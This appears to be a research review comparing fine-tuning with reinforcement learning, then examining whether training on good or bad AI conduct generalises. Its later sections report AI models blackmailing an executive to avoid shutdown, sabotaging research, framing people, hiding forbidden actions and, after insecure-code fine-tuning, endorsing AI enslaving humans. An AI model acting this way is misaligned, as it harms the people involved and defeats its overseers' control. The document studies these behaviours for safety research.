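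The team also compared reinforcement learning with training on pairs of better and worse answers, using the same prompts and starting model. In this experiment, most of reinforcement learning's advantage was on familiar constraints. It led by ten points on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but by just over one on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). When training started from an earlier version of the model, the leads were about nine points and three.

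More recent tests go beyond rules that a program can check. *LIFT* (2026) describes AdvancedIF, in which experts wrote an average of 6 to 10 criteria for each of 1,645 prompts, and ComplexConstraints, which has 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Both projects found that training with rewards based on such criteria improved results on held-out tests of instruction following. Neither released its training data, so outsiders can't judge how much those tests differed from it.

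### The claim that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a task between training and testing. They used Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained it further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each.

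One task was a card game in which the model uses arithmetic to combine the values of four cards into 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the change. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and an image version. Further tests of the image versions kept the rules but changed the pictures, using red cards after training on black ones and other cities after training in New York.

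| Test | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Routes in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Routes in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

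SFT made the model worse on every test, and on routes with new directions the model lost an ability it had before SFT. The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is more mixed. Its gains were large on new pictures but only three or four points on new card values, where the model still failed about 85% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also used feedback that plain imitation lacks. After a wrong answer, a checking program described the error and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved the score on new card values by 6.0 points with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with a single check and the same computing budget.

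Reinforcement learning did not work without SFT. Every run of the card game that started from the base model failed, because the answers were too long and rambling for the program to score. Starting from a model with far too much SFT also failed, because the model kept applying the old card values. Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT was a necessary first stage for this model.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

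In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model for up to 15 epochs. Like Chu's team, they saw accuracy under new rules collapse. The models could still follow the new rules early in training, but lost that ability with further training on the same wording.

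A diagnostic test stated a new rule in the prompt but scored answers by the old one. Llama succeeded on 68% of these problems, compared with 71% of ordinary card problems. It could still play the game but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

The remedy was to vary that part. In some runs the card values changed from example to example, and in others the training answers included worked reasoning. The table gives Llama's success rates:

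| Training | Usual values | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied values | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| Worked reasoning, varied values | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

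Varying the face cards' values in training solved the problem when the cards counted as 5, but hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu's own test. That test combines a new rule with arithmetic on larger numbers than any in training, and only worked reasoning helped with the larger numbers. Similarly, in Sokoban, varying the names of the moves raised Qwen's success with new names from zero to between 84% and 92%, but did not help with two-box puzzles. Five-card problems remained hard for every method. Reinforcement learning gave the best result on them for Llama, but not for Qwen.

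The comparison with reinforcement learning favours SFT in some ways. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that Lin's team had first trained on the same games with reinforcement learning. They also picked the checkpoint with the best average on the test variants, and their reinforcement learning run for Llama on Sokoban reached only 43% even under the original rules. The experiment is convincing evidence that unvaried prompts caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that SFT could match reinforcement learning without using reasoning from a model trained with it.

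### Longer training, better solutions and more attempts

Ren and colleagues tested transfer to different types of task by training on mathematics and testing on code and science. After one epoch, they found large gains in mathematics and little or no gain elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. Several scores outside mathematics recovered only with longer training, so researchers who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

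The content of the solutions mattered at least as much. These are results for the base version of Qwen3 14B after eight epochs on about 20,000 examples:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Code | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same problems, final solution only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
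| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The number game resembles Chu's card game and teaches no science or programming, yet training on it improved the model at both. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up general habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. Training on poor solutions lowered its code score by 17 points, a drop that could easily be mistaken for a failure of SFT itself. The starting model also mattered, since a 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse. It kept writing very long answers, as if it had copied the form of the reasoning without the substance.

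They also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while the results on general abilities were mixed. The two methods used different amounts of total compute, and the SFT answers came from a larger model, so these results don't show that SFT is better in general.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance. In reinforcement learning, the model usually makes several attempts at each problem, eight in their runs, while an SFT dataset often has one solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem scored below that.

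Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used. With about 39,000 correct solutions, SFT nearly matched reinforcement learning, and after they added 98,000 incorrect ones, it matched it. SFT outperformed reinforcement learning with the best mixture, which took 90% of its solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger Qwen model. They found that larger sets contained more of the rarer methods of solving a problem, and they attribute much of the benefit to these methods.

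Some of the gap may again be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2 and the model trained on the larger Qwen's solutions scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so the second model was probably not giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 45.7, which accounts for about three of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

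Most of the solutions in Hou's best dataset depended on earlier reinforcement learning, as did Lin's worked reasoning. The replies to Chu therefore establish that models can learn skills that generalise through SFT, given varied prompts, good solutions and enough training, but not that they can discover those skills through SFT alone. Work on models that read images has moved in the same direction, and *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap in generalisation between the two methods by filtering the SFT data.

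Most developers use both methods, so the more practical question is how to combine them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak and can do harm when it is strong. It also cites a 2026 study which found that bugs in the training software explained some of the gains that several newer methods had appeared to show over plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With the bugs fixed, the plain sequence did best.

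## Does fine-tuning on good or bad conduct carry over to new situations?

Fine-tuning on a small set of good or bad examples can change a model's conduct in quite different situations, but sometimes the change appears only in situations similar to the examples. In experiments at Anthropic, training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas changed how it acted when it faced dilemmas itself. Training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits. In 2025, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

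### Eighty answers in 2021

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), from OpenAI, provided early evidence that a few examples of conduct can change many answers. Solaiman and Dennison wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 80 questions with professionally written answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and only ten targeted topics the models had handled badly.

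Training lasted two epochs, or only 40 updates at the batch size of four used for all but the smallest model. The researchers trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check whether good writing alone would have the same effect.

Each model then answered 40 new questions three times. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than both the base and control models, and the benefit grew with model size. The control models fell between the other two groups on an automatic toxicity score, so good writing explained only part of the improvement.

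Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question. One of the six was about how to make classmates like you, and a training question was about what would make someone more likable. Solaiman and Dennison suspected the models were drawing on similar views already in the pretraining text. LIMA's developers later used a similarly small number of safety examples, 13 out of 1,000.

The test questions were new but still fairly close to the training data, because they had the same question-and-answer format and covered the topics for which the researchers had written positions. The results were more mixed when the models completed open-ended phrases about social groups, and some of the smaller tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, since GPT-3 was not yet working as an agent that could send emails or run programs.

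### Training Claude on its own dilemmas and other people's

Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4, Anthropic's main model family in 2025, used ordinary conversations, but the models were increasingly working as agents. In fictional tests, they sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an agent reading company emails learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

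Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would prevent this. They mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both before publishing the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about the test from the web.

The team's main tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One involved blackmail, another sabotaging research, and a third framing someone for a crime. The team first tried training on similar scenarios. They generated thousands and kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted. This training reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

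The team then gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on the new answers worked much better. The new answers more often discussed why an action would be wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had simply not taken it.

Another dataset reversed the roles. A user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and took no action itself. The table gives the results for Sonnet 4:

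| Training examples | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

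Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. Claude drafted each answer in the advice data, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Without this rewriting, the same kind of conversation barely helped (last row). Skipping a separate step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, made no clear difference.

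### Why a better test score did not mean a better audit

Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, most of them unlike the honeypots. Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of dilemmas.

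Released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues think that training on scenarios like those in the test corrected a symptom of a broader problem. A model can fit such data by learning to show restraint when it recognises a prompt with a strong goal and a tempting piece of information, without learning anything about deception elsewhere. Advice on copyright disputes and family quarrels has no such common pattern, so the principles behind the answers may be the easiest thing for the model to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

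Training on cases that resemble a test also makes the test less useful. A low blackmail rate normally suggests that a model is safer, but after such training it may mean only that the model has learned to handle cases like those in the test.

### Stories, documents and the name Claude

The team also tried to change what the model had learned about AI systems before it took part in any conversation. The team suspected that a model with no relevant safety training treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction stories usually go. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct was partly tied to the Claude character.

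To weaken those expectations, the team trained base models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with smaller Haiku models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

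Models that remembered the constitution better were also less likely to blackmail, which the team took as a sign that these models had absorbed its content rather than just memorised it. But models trained on more documents would probably do better on both measures, so the correlation is not strong evidence. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Opus 4.5, a further sign that the training had not fully produced a general disposition.

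Documents of this kind can also change what a model learns from later examples, by first teaching it about the reasons for the behavior in them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values.

### A larger experiment with little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from a similar idea. It describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose the right action. Another was trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no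 safety training.

Three models, trained on documents about good AIs, bad AIs, or neither, ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about fictional scenarios like those in the documents. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were a little less like the documents. In realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. Tests of the models as agents showed no clear difference on average.

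Two of the conversation tests were exceptions. In the blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better, as in Anthropic's experiments. In a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. OpenAI had no good explanation, but suggested that either kind of document might make failures of conduct more noticeable to the model, which would help it learn from later training.

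The two companies' results do not directly contradict each other, because their methods differed. Anthropic wrote its stories to match a detailed constitution and followed them with training on conversations, some of it aimed at safety. OpenAI used someone else's documents and deliberately left out safety training. Still, OpenAI used more than ten times as much text as Anthropic's 30 million tokens of stories, so quantity alone does not make good conduct carry over to new situations.

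### Anthropic's own doubts

Seven months after Kutasov's results, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, not the result of a controlled experiment, so it can't be weighed against Kutasov's percentages. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that serious misconduct continued, but they alone don't show whether the cause was safety training that failed to generalise, another fault in training, or something else.

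The two Anthropic teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kutasov's most direct form of training generalised poorly, which is Lindsey's point. But Kutasov's more successful datasets show that poor generalisation isn't inevitable, at least for Sonnet 4 on the team's tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that their audits could miss harmful behaviour and that they had no systematic evidence about larger models. Their success on Sonnet 4 may not carry over to the much more capable models Anthropic had by December 2026.

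### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of narrow training with broad effects involves bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The examples included no hostile remarks or opinions about people or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, including what it would wish for and what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. In some, the model argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

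In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The answers in the two insecure datasets were identical, so the misalignment depended on the assistant appearing to deceive someone, not just on the flawed code. Developers have since used this finding in inoculation prompting, where they openly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere.

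Models trained for several epochs on a smaller set of insecure code examples became less misaligned than models trained once on all 6,000, with the same number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues found the reverse for reasoning, where models learned more from repeated examples than from new ones. A possible explanation is that models can memorise particular answers from a small set, whereas with a large set they learn what the examples have in common, which is mainly harmful intent.

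The misalignment, though broad, was also strongest when the questions or answers resembled the training data in form. The model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format resembling code. Another model, trained to answer with lists of numbers that had sinister associations, such as 666, gave misaligned answers mainly when new questions were laid out like those in training.

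Later work showed that the effect also occurs in small models and with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters.

OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity, associated with villainous characters in the pretraining text, that became stronger in misaligned models. Artificially increasing it made an ordinary model misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. Anthropic's persona selection model, a similar theory of why AI assistants turn out so human-like, holds that training selects among characters the model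 learned to imitate in pretraining. On this view, secretly sabotaging users' code fits a malicious character better than a kind one, so training on such answers makes other malicious behaviour more likely too.

This theory fits the security class experiment, because a helpful teacher would also write flawed code on request. It doesn't explain as well why the misaligned models behaved normally most of the time. Even if the theory is right, text about bad AIs isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI's model trained on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AIs did no worse on a test of emergent misalignment than the model trained without them. Reading about another AI's bad conduct seems to teach a model something different from practising it as the assistant.

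### When conduct spreads and when it stays narrow

Of the conditions that help conduct carry over to new situations, varied training data has the most support. Training on a larger set of distinct insecure programs made bad conduct carry over more than repeated passes over a smaller set did. To test good conduct, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their reinforcement learning exercises. The model improved slightly faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks and the users' requests stayed the same.

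Stated reasons helped in every comparison that Kutasov's team made, both for dilemmas like the test and for advice unlike it. The rewriting step that added the reasons may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as by making the advice itself better. Reasons alone are not enough, however. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, and the larger set of test-like dilemmas discussed values at length but still improved the audit results less than the advice did. Bad conduct can also spread without stated reasons, since the insecure code came with none.

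How much a test differs from the training data matters mainly for interpreting the result, because improvement on similar cases can come from either a habit or a general disposition. Only tests that differ from the training data in both subject and form can distinguish the two. The advice experiment is the strongest evidence for a general disposition because its training data differed from the honeypots in both ways.

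There is little evidence about how many epochs are best for teaching good conduct. Solaiman and Dennison used two because informal tests in earlier OpenAI experiments had given the best results at about that number. Kutasov's team improved its results by adding new examples and rewriting old ones. If training on good conduct works like training on the insecure code, many passes over a few demonstrations would tend to teach those particular answers, and a developer would do better to write more varied ones. This is still a guess, and testing it would require training on the same good examples for different numbers of epochs and measuring the results in situations very different from the training data.
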